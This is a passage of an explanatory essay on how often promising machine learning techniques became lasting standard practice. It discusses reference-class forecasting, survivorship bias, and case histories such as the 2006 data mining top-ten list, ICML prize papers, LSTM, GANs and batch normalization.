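# How often promising machine learning techniques became lasting standard practice

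## What it means for a technique to last

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. A technique is a specific, reusable way to build or train such a program. Researchers constantly propose new techniques, most of them with encouraging results. Some become famous, and a few become standard practice, meaning that a competent team uses them by default, without anyone having to argue for them.

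It is hard to say how few promising techniques last, because there is no agreed survival rate and two careful counts of the same techniques can differ several-fold. The rate still matters to laboratories and funders, who have to divide money and people among research directions before anyone knows which will succeed. A sensible division, or research portfolio, depends partly on how often promising work lasts.

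### Networks, optimizers and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made of layers of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as the adjustment of those connections in response to data. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts them. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as a specific implementation of gradient descent, a method that works out which way to move each weight to reduce the network's error and then takes a step in that direction. Adam is a popular optimizer. The size of the step, called the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, which is a setting that people choose before a training run, whereas the network learns its weights during the run. An engineer might try a learning rate of 0.01, find it too high, and start again with 0.003.

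Researchers usually test a technique by running it on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and comparing its score with that of a baseline, the existing method it is meant to replace. These comparisons can easily mislead. Training the same network twice from different random starting points produces somewhat different scores. The size of this variation is called the noise floor, and a gain smaller than that means little. A team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the baseline. A controlled retest is a later study that compares many proposed techniques with the same baseline under the same conditions.

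Until about 2017, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the default design for language tasks such as translation and summarisation was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues then proposed the Transformer, which has no recurrence, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention compares each position with the others and uses the comparisons to compute a weighted sum of information from across the sequence for each position. A small network then processes each position separately. During training, the hardware can work on all the positions in a sentence at once. The larger of the two main models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips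 and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. Two years later, variants of the Transformer led most of the field's public rankings.

An alignment agenda is larger than any of these. It is a research programme, spanning many papers, that aims at alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Interpretability, the effort to understand the inner workings of neural networks, is one such agenda. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, is a technique that refines a model by using people's judgements of its outputs as a reward signal.

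### Forecasting from similar cases

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. If 30 of 200 new restaurants close within a year, the base rate of closure for that reference class is 15 per cent. A forecaster who starts from such a figure takes the outside view, while one who reasons from the details of a particular restaurant, such as its chef or street, takes the inside view.

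In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) described the distinction as one between an "internal" and an "external" approach. They had noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier deadlines, and they called this the planning fallacy. Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. Each hitch is unlikely, but if there are ten independent hitches, each with a 7 per cent chance, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will happen. People who think through a plan step by step overlook this combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing the possible hitches.

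In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After a year of work, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and every estimate fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as the others because he hadn't connected it with what he knew about those teams until Kahneman asked. The team carried on, and the book took eight years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the curriculum, so whether the project succeeded depends on whether success means completion or use.

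The story is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke. The case for the outside view has to rest on the more general argument that a well-chosen reference class shows a forecaster roughly where the answer lies. The best-known version of this argument is in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they neglect past statistics and anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. The same habit makes people too cautious about single gambles, because they overlook how risk evens out over many of them. Both errors matter to a research portfolio. The method has since become part of ordinary planning. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference class forecasts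 alongside their traditional methods.

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting a book's sales, who could compare it with books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class supplies the most data but may be too varied to be informative, while the narrowest may hold too few cases to show the full range of outcomes. Someone assessing a new optimizer faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to compare it with all machine learning proposals, all optimizers, or only the few that resemble it.

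A forecaster who takes the outside view should still consider the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky argue that the right prediction lies between the class average and the value suggested by the forecaster's impression. The better such impressions have predicted past outcomes, the further the prediction should move from the average. Suppose that one technique in ten lasts, and that an expert's enthusiasm for a new one, taken at face value, suggests a 60 per cent chance. If experts' impressions deserve a weight of one fifth, the forecast should be 20 per cent. If they have no predictive value, it should stay at 10 per cent.

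### Three choices behind every survival rate

A survival rate is the share of promising techniques that lasted. It depends on which techniques count as promising, which of those count as having lasted, and how many years are allowed. The promising techniques could include every published proposal, only those that beat a baseline on a benchmark, or only those from prize-winning papers.

A technique's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, as an example from medicine shows. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports on 101 articles published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, each of which clearly promised a major use in treatment or prevention. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use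 and one was in wide use. The success rate is therefore 27, 19, 5 or 1 per cent, depending on which outcome counts as success, so both supporters and critics of basic research can quote the list accurately.

The time allowed matters just as much. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites earlier work which found that, when a basic discovery in medicine does reach patients, the median wait until the first highly cited human study is 24 years. If that holds generally, a count that stops at 20 years misses more than half of the eventual successes. Machine learning moves faster, but the choice of period can still mislead. A count of language methods that closed in 2016 would have listed recurrent networks as standard, a year before the Transformer, which replaced them, appeared in June 2017. The Transformer cannot pass a strict ten-year test until June 2027,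 although it is already standard.

When researchers make these choices separately, their results are hard to compare. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured the delay between health research and its use. Few were comparable because they measured different things, in different ways, at different points in time. They concluded that the studies as a whole were of limited use to people who decide research spending.

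### Five outcomes

Many techniques fall between lasting and failing, so those two categories are too coarse for the numerator. Five outcomes cover most cases. The right-hand column below shows how an invented group of 100 promising techniques might divide among them ten years after publication.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Competent teams use the technique by default | 10 |
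| Standard in a niche | It is the default for one bounded kind of task or setting | 15 |
| Absorbed | Nobody uses it as proposed, but its main idea lives on in a successor | 20 |
| Revived after neglect | It fell out of use and later came back | 0 |
| Gone | It is out of use and has no clear successor | 55 |

The survival rate is 10 per cent if only techniques that became general standard practice count. It rises to 25 per cent if techniques that survive in niches are included, and to 45 per cent if absorbed techniques are included too. Writers using different definitions can therefore correctly report either that nine in ten techniques fail or that nearly half survive.

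The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. Suppose the 100 techniques were the most talked-about of 2,000 proposals, and none of the other 1,900 became standard. The strict rate would then be 10 per cent for the 100 techniques and 0.5 per cent for all 2,000.

Two of the categories need care. To classify a technique as "absorbed", a rater must judge whether a later method derives from it or only resembles it, and inventors have an interest in claiming influence. A generous rater could move many of the 55 into that row. The number of "revived" techniques depends on when the count takes place, because nobody can tell at ten years whether a technique that looks gone will return. If researchers rediscover five of the 55 in year fifteen and they become standard, the ten-year rate remains 10 per cent, but the twenty-year rate rises to 15 per cent, provided that none of the original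 ten has dropped out by then.

### Why the list has to come first

In the invented example, someone wrote down the 100 names at the start. In practice, people often work backwards from memory, and they are more likely to remember the techniques that lasted. Judging only from those techniques is survivorship bias.

Omitting forgotten techniques can greatly inflate survival rates. If a researcher rebuilt the same list of 100 techniques ten years later from current textbooks and colleagues' recollections, it might include all 25 still in use, half of the 20 that were absorbed, and only five of the 55 that are gone. On this list of 40, the strict survival rate would be 25 per cent instead of 10, and the most generous rate would be 87.5 per cent instead of 45. The researcher could not tell from the list that 60 techniques were missing. The omission also distorts explanations of success. If all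 the surviving techniques are simple, simplicity looks like the reason they survived, but the forgotten ones may have been just as simple.

The safeguard is a cohort, which is a list of techniques or agendas fixed at one date, before anyone knew which would last, and then followed. The 101 medical articles come close to being one. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis published the original count in 2003, long after the articles appeared, but they chose the articles by the promises in the text, regardless of what came of them. An old conference programme or textbook can serve as a cohort for machine learning, though the few cohorts of that kind are small.

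### Techniques, ideas and agendas

A list of techniques also has to keep to one kind of item. The 2017 Transformer, for example, combined several techniques. Vaswani and colleagues took residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output), layer normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a layer), the Adam optimizer, and dropout (which randomly blanks out some of the network's values during training) from earlier work. Attention was older too, though earlier systems had nearly always attached it to a recurrent network. To mark word order, they added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves, but letting the network learn its own position markers gave nearly identical results, so that part could have been changed without harming the rest.

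A larger part of the original design did change. It had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the GPT models dropped the encoder and kept a single stack of self-attention and feed-forward blocks that predicts each token from those before it. A rater could fairly mark "the encoder-decoder Transformer" as absorbed in today's language models, but would mark "stacked self-attention" as standard.

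Broad ideas last more often than specific techniques because an idea lasts if any one of its versions does, while a technique lasts only if its particular details hold up against every rival. Suppose an idea has ten versions, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming standard. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 10 per cent. Real families of methods share assumptions and hardware, so their odds should lie between those two figures, and the survival rate for ideas will usually be much higher than the rate for techniques drawn from the same papers.

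It is less clear what it would mean for a research agenda to last. People may work on an agenda for decades because they still want to reach its goal, even if none of its methods has become standard. An agenda may also end while one of its techniques remains in everyday engineering use under another name. A base rate for techniques is weak evidence about agendas until someone shows that the two are alike in relevant ways, and whether they are is disputed.

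## What became of celebrated methods from past decades

Few people in machine learning have listed promising techniques and then tracked what became of them. Data mining researchers came close in December 2006, when they chose ten top algorithms at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM). Data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, shares many methods with machine learning. The list is now twenty years old, so we can follow its algorithms for longer than the usual ten years.

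### The ten algorithms of 2006

*Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) lists ten algorithms chosen by nomination and vote. In September 2006 the organisers asked the winners of two research awards in the field to nominate up to ten algorithms each, and all but one replied. The organisers dropped every algorithm with fewer than 50 citations on Google Scholar, which left 18. The award winners and the programme committees of three data mining conferences then voted on these to select the ten. At a panel on 21 December, the 145 attendees held an open vote and picked the same ten.

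The table below gives each algorithm's status in late 2026. The outcomes are judgements about common practice and are not based on a survey of users.

| Algorithm | What it does | Position in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Sorts data points into groups around moving centres | Usual first choice for grouping unlabelled data | Standard |
| Support vector machine | Separates two classes with the widest possible gap | Common on small data sets with many measurements, such as brain scans | Niche |
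| EM | Fits models with hidden variables by alternating between guessing the variables and refitting the model | Usual way to fit a mixture of several distributions | Niche |
| PageRank | Scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it | Common for ranking the members of a network | Niche |
| k nearest neighbours | Labels a case by a vote among the most similar known cases | Simple classifier and a frequent check on the quality of learned features | Niche |
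| Naive Bayes | Combines clues as if they were independent of one another | Quick baseline for sorting text, and part of some spam filters | Niche |
| CART | Builds a decision tree by splitting the data in two again and again | Used alone where people need to read the rules | Niche |
| C4.5 | Builds a decision tree whose splits can have more than two branches | Replaced by a successor | Absorbed |
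| Apriori | Finds items that often occur together, such as groceries in a basket | Faster methods keep its main shortcut | Absorbed |
| AdaBoost | Combines many weak classifiers in a weighted vote | Replaced by gradient boosting | Absorbed |

On this coding, the twenty-year survival rate is 10 per cent if only general standard practice counts, 70 per cent if niche use also counts, and 100 per cent if absorbed techniques count too. Another rater could reasonably regard EM, nearest neighbours and CART as ordinary tools that nobody has to defend, which would raise the first rate to 40 per cent, or judge that support vector machines and naive Bayes are no longer the default anywhere, which would lower the second to 50 per cent.

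The vote for C4.5 shows that even experts can celebrate a method after it has been replaced. C5.0, which was faster and more accurate, had succeeded it in 1997, nine years before the vote. But C5.0 was a commercial product, while researchers and teachers could download C4.5 free of charge. k-means was older. Researchers in several disciplines had invented it independently between the 1950s and 1967. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Wu and colleagues listed serious faults, including that a poor choice of starting centres can produce a poor grouping, but still called it the most widely used method of its kind. Most software now picks the starting centres by a better rule, introduced in 2007, and then repeats the same two steps.

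The organisers of this list had told nominators to choose algorithms that other researchers already used and cited widely, so its high rates show how long established methods stay in use but not how often new methods become established. Even the youngest of the ten, PageRank, dated from 1998, and a technique that has lasted eight years has already survived the period in which most proposals disappear.

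Including the eight nominees that lost the vote makes the cohort somewhat less select. ICDM's published candidate list shows that citations had little to do with the result. HITS, a rival of PageRank, lost with 2,240 citations, while naive Bayes won with 51, one more than the minimum. Each count was for a single representative article, so an old method that everyone knew could score poorly. Three of the losers are now standard in a niche: FP-growth, PrefixSpan, which finds frequent sequences, and gSpan, which finds recurring patterns in networks. FP-growth does the same job as Apriori but packs the records into a compact tree, so it doesn't have to generate and test long lists of candidate combinations. Spark, a widely used system for processing large data sets, includes FP-growth but not Apriori. Later methods for streaming data build on a fourth loser, BIRCH, a clustering method for very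 large data sets. The remaining four have fallen out of use or are confined to small research communities.

The rate for all 18 nominees is 6 per cent by the strict definition, 56 per cent if niches count and 78 per cent by the most generous definition. Seven of the ten winners are still standard somewhere, compared with three of the eight losers, so the vote may have had some predictive value. But the difference would vanish if a rater judged that two of those seven winners were no longer standard anywhere and that one more loser still was.

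None of the 18 nominees was a neural network. The list also omitted random forests and gradient boosting, two ways to combine decision trees that were in print by 2001 and later became standard for tabular data. A survival rate for the list therefore excludes techniques that its experts overlooked. The list may also have helped its methods last. Wu and Kumar (2006), in *Top 10 Algorithms in Data Mining*, hoped it would inspire more researchers to explore the ten, and a method that teachers and software developers adopt because it is on a famous list has an advantage over equally good methods that are not on it.

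### Prize-winning papers

Conference prizes go to new papers, so selecting papers by prize avoids the bias towards established methods. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's two largest research meetings. ICML (2017) named one best paper and three honourable mentions, and ICML (2018) named two best papers and three runners-up, which gives a cohort of nine papers.

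| Topic and year | Contribution | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, 2017 (best paper) | Estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were missing, without retraining | Absorbed |
| The Gumbel trick, 2017 | Uses random noise to estimate a sum that is too large to compute | Gone |
| Policy sketches, 2017 | Teaches a program several tasks from short outlines of their steps | Gone |
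| Symmetric properties, 2017 | Proves that one approach can estimate several statistics, such as entropy | Theory |
| Obfuscated gradients, 2018 (best paper) | Breaks defences against images altered to fool a network | Niche |
| Delayed impact, 2018 (best paper) | Analyses how fairness rules affect groups over time | Theory |
| Differentiable games, 2018 | Helps competing networks to settle down during training | Gone |
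| Frequent directions, 2018 | Summarises a huge table of numbers in little memory | Gone |
| Fairness without demographics, 2018 | Protects the worst-served group without knowing who belongs to it | Absorbed |

Seven of the nine papers offered a reusable technique. None of the seven techniques has become general standard practice, one is standard in a niche, and two survive in successors. The rate is therefore 0 per cent for general standard practice, 14 per cent if niche use counts, and 43 per cent if successors count too. With all nine papers in the denominator, the rates are 0, 11 and 33 per cent. The papers are between eight and nine and a half years old, so these figures could still change before the ten-year mark. Some of the techniques classed as "gone" were never widely used.

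Researchers who test defences against maliciously altered images now routinely design attacks for each defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took this approach with nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them worked only by hiding the information that an attacker normally uses to search for a damaging change to an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found ways around this obstacle, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

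Prize committees don't always try to pick methods that engineers will use. AIhub's *NeurIPS outstanding paper awards* (2020) reports that the 2019 winner at NeurIPS solved an old theoretical problem, how to efficiently find a boundary between two classes when some of the labels are wrong. Such a proof can remain correct and important without changing what engineers do. But committees sometimes explicitly consider whether work will last. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) says that the organisers cut 53 candidates to 22 partly by judging each paper's potential to last. If the organisers released the shortlist, someone could track those 22 papers over time.

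Ideas can be hard to score after only a few years. A rater would have had good reason in 2021 to write off the idea in another prize-winner, "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations", but would now have to call it absorbed. Vector Institute's *Vector Researchers Win Top Honours at NeurIPS 2018* (2018) names the paper as one of the four best at that year's meeting. An ordinary network transforms its input in a fixed number of layers. The paper replaced the layers with an equation that describes how the data change continuously, and used a standard numerical solver that sets the number of steps. Networks of this type were slow to train and never became a default. But the paper also used such an equation to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. In 2022 a group that included Ricky Chen, one of the paper's authors, found a way to train models of that sort with much less computation,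 called flow matching. Closely related methods went into leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.

### Why test-of-time awards give no rate

The same conferences also honour old papers. ICML gives outstanding paper awards for exemplary work in the current year and a test-of-time award for a paper from ten years earlier that has had substantial impact (ICML, 2020). The test-of-time winners don't show how often work lasts, because the committees choose them for having lasted. According to ICML's *Test-of-Time Award* (2023), the organisers considered every paper from the 2013 meeting and picked three that later researchers had often cited and built on. The number of winners depends on how many prizes the committee gives, so it would be much the same whether nearly all of a decade's work lasted or almost none did.

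The awards are still useful for checking earlier judgements. Agarwal and colleagues report that the 2026 prize had a shortlist of eight papers from those accepted in 2016 and one winner, "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning". None of the three papers given best-paper prizes in 2016 won it. One year is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, but the same comparison over twenty years would show whether prize committees can recognise lasting work early.

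The 2026 winner also shows that a paper can win the award after its technique has gone out of use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The 2016 method ran many copies of the learner in parallel, and each copy updated a shared network without waiting for the others. Within about a year, researchers found that copies that waited for one another performed at least as well and made better use of graphics chips. Parallel learners are still common, but few now use the uncoordinated updates that gave the paper its title. The method counts as absorbed on the five-outcome scale.

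### Neural networks, abandoned and revived

Neural networks have had an uneven history. In the 1950s, researchers in pattern recognition tried to build machines that could learn from examples. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) describes how Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen began in 1955 by trying to distinguish a printed A from an O, because they considered straight lines too simple and faces too complicated. Research groups used different machines, methods and data, and by the 1960s they had no good way to compare their systems. Publicity went well beyond the little evidence there was. When Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

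A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, a simple rule adjusts the weights in the direction that would correct it. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a set. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of what perceptrons cannot do, whatever their weights. For example, a perceptron with two inputs can't detect when exactly one is on. For it to respond to either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold. For it to stay off when both inputs are off, the threshold can't be negative. The sum of the weights must then exceed the threshold too, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

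An extra layer of units removes this limit, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't train one because it gave no way to tell which hidden units had caused a mistake. Backpropagation solved this problem by working backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Several people had worked out versions of it before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986. By the late 1990s, banks were using such networks to read cheques, but most machine learning researchers had moved on to methods that were easier to train and analyse. In 2006, the data mining experts nominated no neural networks.

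Backpropagation's revival came in 2012, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. A deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, trained by backpropagation on two graphics chips, left the right answer out of its top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Today backpropagation trains practically every neural network, including the largest language models. A rater would have classed it as a niche method in 1996 and 2006, and as standard in 2016.

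### The methods that took over in the 1990s

Support vector machines were the most prominent of the methods that displaced neural networks. Many lines can usually separate two groups of points on a page. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side, on the reasoning that new points are then less likely to fall on the wrong side. If no straight line can separate the groups, a function called a kernel compares the points as though they were in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may exist. Training has a single best solution, whereas a neural network can end up with different weights each time it is trained. In 2007 Wu and colleagues called the method a "must try" and praised its accuracy, sound theory and ability to learn from as few as a dozen examples.

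Support vector machines scaled poorly to large datasets. In its basic form, the method compares every training example with every other, so 100,000 examples produce ten billion comparisons, which take up about 80 gigabytes if the computer stores them all. Faster versions existed for straight boundaries, and one of them, Pegasos, received an honourable mention for ICML's test-of-time award in 2017. A more fundamental difficulty was that people had to choose the kernel and usually the features. The winners of the photograph contest in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed features to support vector machines, and the 2012 network won by learning its own. The older method often still does well when each example has many measurements but there are too few examples for a large network to learn from.

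Boosting is the clearest case of an idea that lasted longer than its first form. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, trains a series of weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than chance. After each round it gives more weight to the examples the last classifier got wrong, so the next one concentrates on them. The classifiers then take a weighted vote, in which one with an error rate ε has a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.42 at an error rate of 30 per cent and 0.10 at 45 per cent. The method was simple and surprisingly accurate, and from 2001 it was used in the first face detectors fast enough for ordinary cameras.

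Around the same time, Jerome Friedman generalised the procedure. In gradient boosting, each new decision tree predicts the errors that remain after all the earlier trees, which lets the method handle many kinds of prediction besides yes-or-no questions. A fast version called XGBoost spread quickly through data science competitions, and its developers counted it in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that one competition site published in 2015. Gradient boosting is still a default for data in tables, such as insurance records, although neural networks trained for that purpose have begun to compete with it. AdaBoost has become rare, so a count of its users alone would suggest decline, even though boosting as a whole is one of the most successful ideas in the field.

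### Layer-by-layer pretraining

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh published a way to train networks with many layers, which most researchers then thought impractical. They built the network from restricted Boltzmann machines, pairs of layers that learn to reproduce typical inputs without labels. The first machine learned patterns in the raw images, the second learned patterns in the output of the first, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network with labelled examples. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the network made 1.25 per cent errors, against 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine. The result helped make deep networks respectable again, and speech recognition groups soon adopted the approach.

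Pretraining networks layer by layer with Boltzmann machines didn't stay standard for long. In 2011 Glorot, Bordes and Bengio showed that networks didn't need pretraining if they had enough labelled examples and used units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 used such units and no Boltzmann machines, and within a few years hardly anyone trained networks layer by layer.

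Raters could disagree about whether the 2006 technique was absorbed. Developers of language models also train a network first on unlabelled data and then refine it for particular uses, which one can see as the same idea in a new form. But they train all the layers at once, on a different task and for a different reason, so one can equally well call their method a later invention with a similar name.

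### Long short-term memory

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is the best example of a technique that a ten-year count would have misclassified. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997 to fix a weakness in recurrent networks. During training, the error signal travels back through every step of the sequence, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network can't learn that an early word affects a much later one. An LSTM keeps a separate memory that it updates mainly by addition, with learned gates controlling what enters and leaves it, so the signal can travel back much further without fading.

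In 2007, LSTM could fairly be called a specialist method at best. Commercial speech recognition relied on an older statistical approach, and machine translation used tables of phrases. Google adopted LSTMs for voice search in 2015 and for translation in 2016. By then, nineteen years after its publication, the technique was standard practice for language. The Transformer appeared the following year and soon displaced it, mainly because Transformers could be trained in parallel. LSTMs are still used in niches such as small forecasting models.

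| Year of the count | Age of LSTM | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10 | Niche at best |
| 2016 | 19 | Standard |
| 2026 | 29 | Niche |

A study that followed LSTM to any one of these dates would have recorded a correct outcome and missed most of the story.

### Three methods of the deep learning boom

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, rose and fell much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed them in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other on the same quantity,

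E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for a real image x, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the random numbers z. The discriminator learns to raise the quantity and the generator to lower it. GANs produced far sharper images than earlier methods, and by the end of 2018 they could generate faces that people easily mistook for photographs.

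Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other, were notoriously hard to train. Training could fail to settle, or the generator could learn to make a few convincing images over and over. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step, train more steadily and cover more of the variety in the data. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol reported that a diffusion model had beaten the best GANs on a standard image benchmark, and within about two years diffusion was the default for image generation. By 2024, when NeurIPS gave the original GAN paper a test-of-time award, most developers of image generators had already switched to other methods. Adversarial training is still used as a component, for instance in systems that synthesise speech or speed up diffusion models.

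Batch normalization has lasted better. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to make deep networks train faster. For each unit, it subtracts the average of the values across a small batch of training examples and divides by their standard deviation. The network then learns how much to scale and shift the results. One image recognition network with batch normalization matched the original's accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became routine in image recognition.

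Batch normalization's inventors thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues made those inputs unstable again by adding noise after the normalization step, and the networks still trained about as well. So a technique can become standard even if the original explanation for it is probably wrong. A more practical problem was that the result for one example depends on the other examples in its batch. Transformers use layer normalization or a simplified version of it, both of which work within a single example. Batch normalization is therefore standard only in the older, convolutional type of image network, while normalization of some kind is standard nearly everywhere.

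Capsule networks had the most famous backer and the least success. In 2017 Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed grouping units into capsules, whose outputs represent whether an object is present and how it is positioned. Capsules that detect parts, such as a nose and a mouth, pass their signals to a capsule for the whole face only if their predictions of the face's position match. The aim was to recognise objects from new angles without training on thousands of examples. The network's error rate was only 0.25 per cent on handwritten digits, but it was 10.6 per cent on small colour photographs, when the best conventional networks were below 4 per cent. Comparing the predictions repeatedly was slow and ran poorly on existing chips and software, and nobody made capsule networks competitive on large image collections. They have fallen out of use, but it may be premature to write them off, since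 a rater in 2006 would have said much the same of LSTM, which later became widely used.

### The limits of case histories

All of these samples are very small. If the ten data mining algorithms were a random sample of established methods, their seven successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 93 per cent for the true success rate. For the seven prize-winning techniques, none of which became general standard practice, the interval would be 0 to 41 per cent. Neither group is a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

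Two raters could agree on every fact about Boltzmann pretraining and still classify it differently. A better study would have several raters classify the methods independently, using the same written definitions, and publish how often they disagreed. It would also need raters from different parts of the field, because brain imaging specialists and language model developers have quite different ideas of what a competent team does by default.

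The individual histories are biased toward famous methods even more than the lists are. Perceptrons, capsule networks and the other methods covered are all well known, so the share of them that lasted is not a meaningful estimate of how often promising techniques last. People remember capsule networks largely because Hinton proposed them, and few could name another image-recognition design from 2017 that did not last.

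Histories also make causes look clearer than they were. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had more labelled data, faster chips, simpler units and newer ways to prevent overfitting than the networks of the 1990s. Any one of these might have made the difference, or only the combination. The historical record can't show which, because that would take an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time.

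## How often methods appear in papers, surveys and released models

Case histories depend on a rater's judgement of what competent teams do. Counting how often methods are used leaves less to judgement and can cover hundreds of methods at once. The counts can come from scientific papers, surveys of people who build models for a living, or published model designs. Which methods appear to have lasted differs noticeably between these sources.

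### Mentions in scientific papers

The broadest recent count, *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026), covers 4.9 million publications. It extended an OECD list of 186 machine learning keywords to 255. It then searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 in OpenAlex, a public database of research, and kept every paper that mentioned at least one keyword. For each of 26 fields, it compared each keyword's share of publications in 1990–2015 with its share in 2016–2025.

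Deep learning and convolutional networks gained share across the fields. Fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees of truth, and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and recombine candidate solutions, lost share, as did the broader terms "image processing" and "data mining". Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between measurements and a numerical outcome, and logistic regression, its counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes, declined in engineering, medicine and the agricultural sciences. Both held steady or grew slightly in the social sciences, business, economics and the humanities.

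Logistic regression was the most common keyword over the whole period, appearing in 11 per cent of the papers, compared with 8 per cent for "machine learning" and 4 per cent for deep learning. Medical researchers often use it to estimate how much a risk factor such as smoking changes the odds of a disease. A deep network may predict the disease more accurately, but it doesn't directly provide that estimate, so it can't simply replace logistic regression.

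The study's year-by-year figures show a pronounced decline in regression's share in the social sciences as well as in health and the life sciences, which seems to contradict the comparison of the two periods. Both results could be right if regression's share rose until about 2016 and then fell, because its average over the later period could still match its average over the earlier one.

Part of the yearly decline may also come from how the researchers counted. Each paper had a weight of one, divided among the keywords it mentioned. An abstract that mentioned only logistic regression added a full point to that method's total, while one that also mentioned machine learning and deep learning would add about a third of a point. If medical researchers kept using regression but began to compare it with a neural network in the same paper, regression's share would fall even if nobody had stopped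 using it.

A method's share of papers can also fall while its use grows. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 machine learning papers mention regression one year, and 30,000 of 300,000 mention it a few years later. Its share has halved, from 20 to 10 per cent, while the number of papers mentioning it has risen by half. To test whether the decline was only relative, Méndez Isla and colleagues compared each keyword's growth with that of all research in the same domain. They found that regression was growing more slowly than research in health and the social sciences. But they describe the comparison as based on the keyword's share of machine learning papers, so a boom in deep learning would still lower the figure for regression.

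None of these figures is a survival rate. The main comparison also has survivorship bias, because it lists only the 25 keywords that were most frequent in 2016–2025 and so leaves out any method that was popular in the 1990s and then disappeared. Several of the most common keywords, including "robot" and "artificial intelligence", aren't techniques. The overlap between the separately published top-25 lists for each period would be closer to a survival rate, although it would measure the popularity of words.

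A dominant method can lose ground quickly. In the yearly figures, convolutional networks led the growth of deep learning from 2015, then levelled off and declined after 2021, while large language models grew fastest from 2022.

### How long scientists keep using a language model

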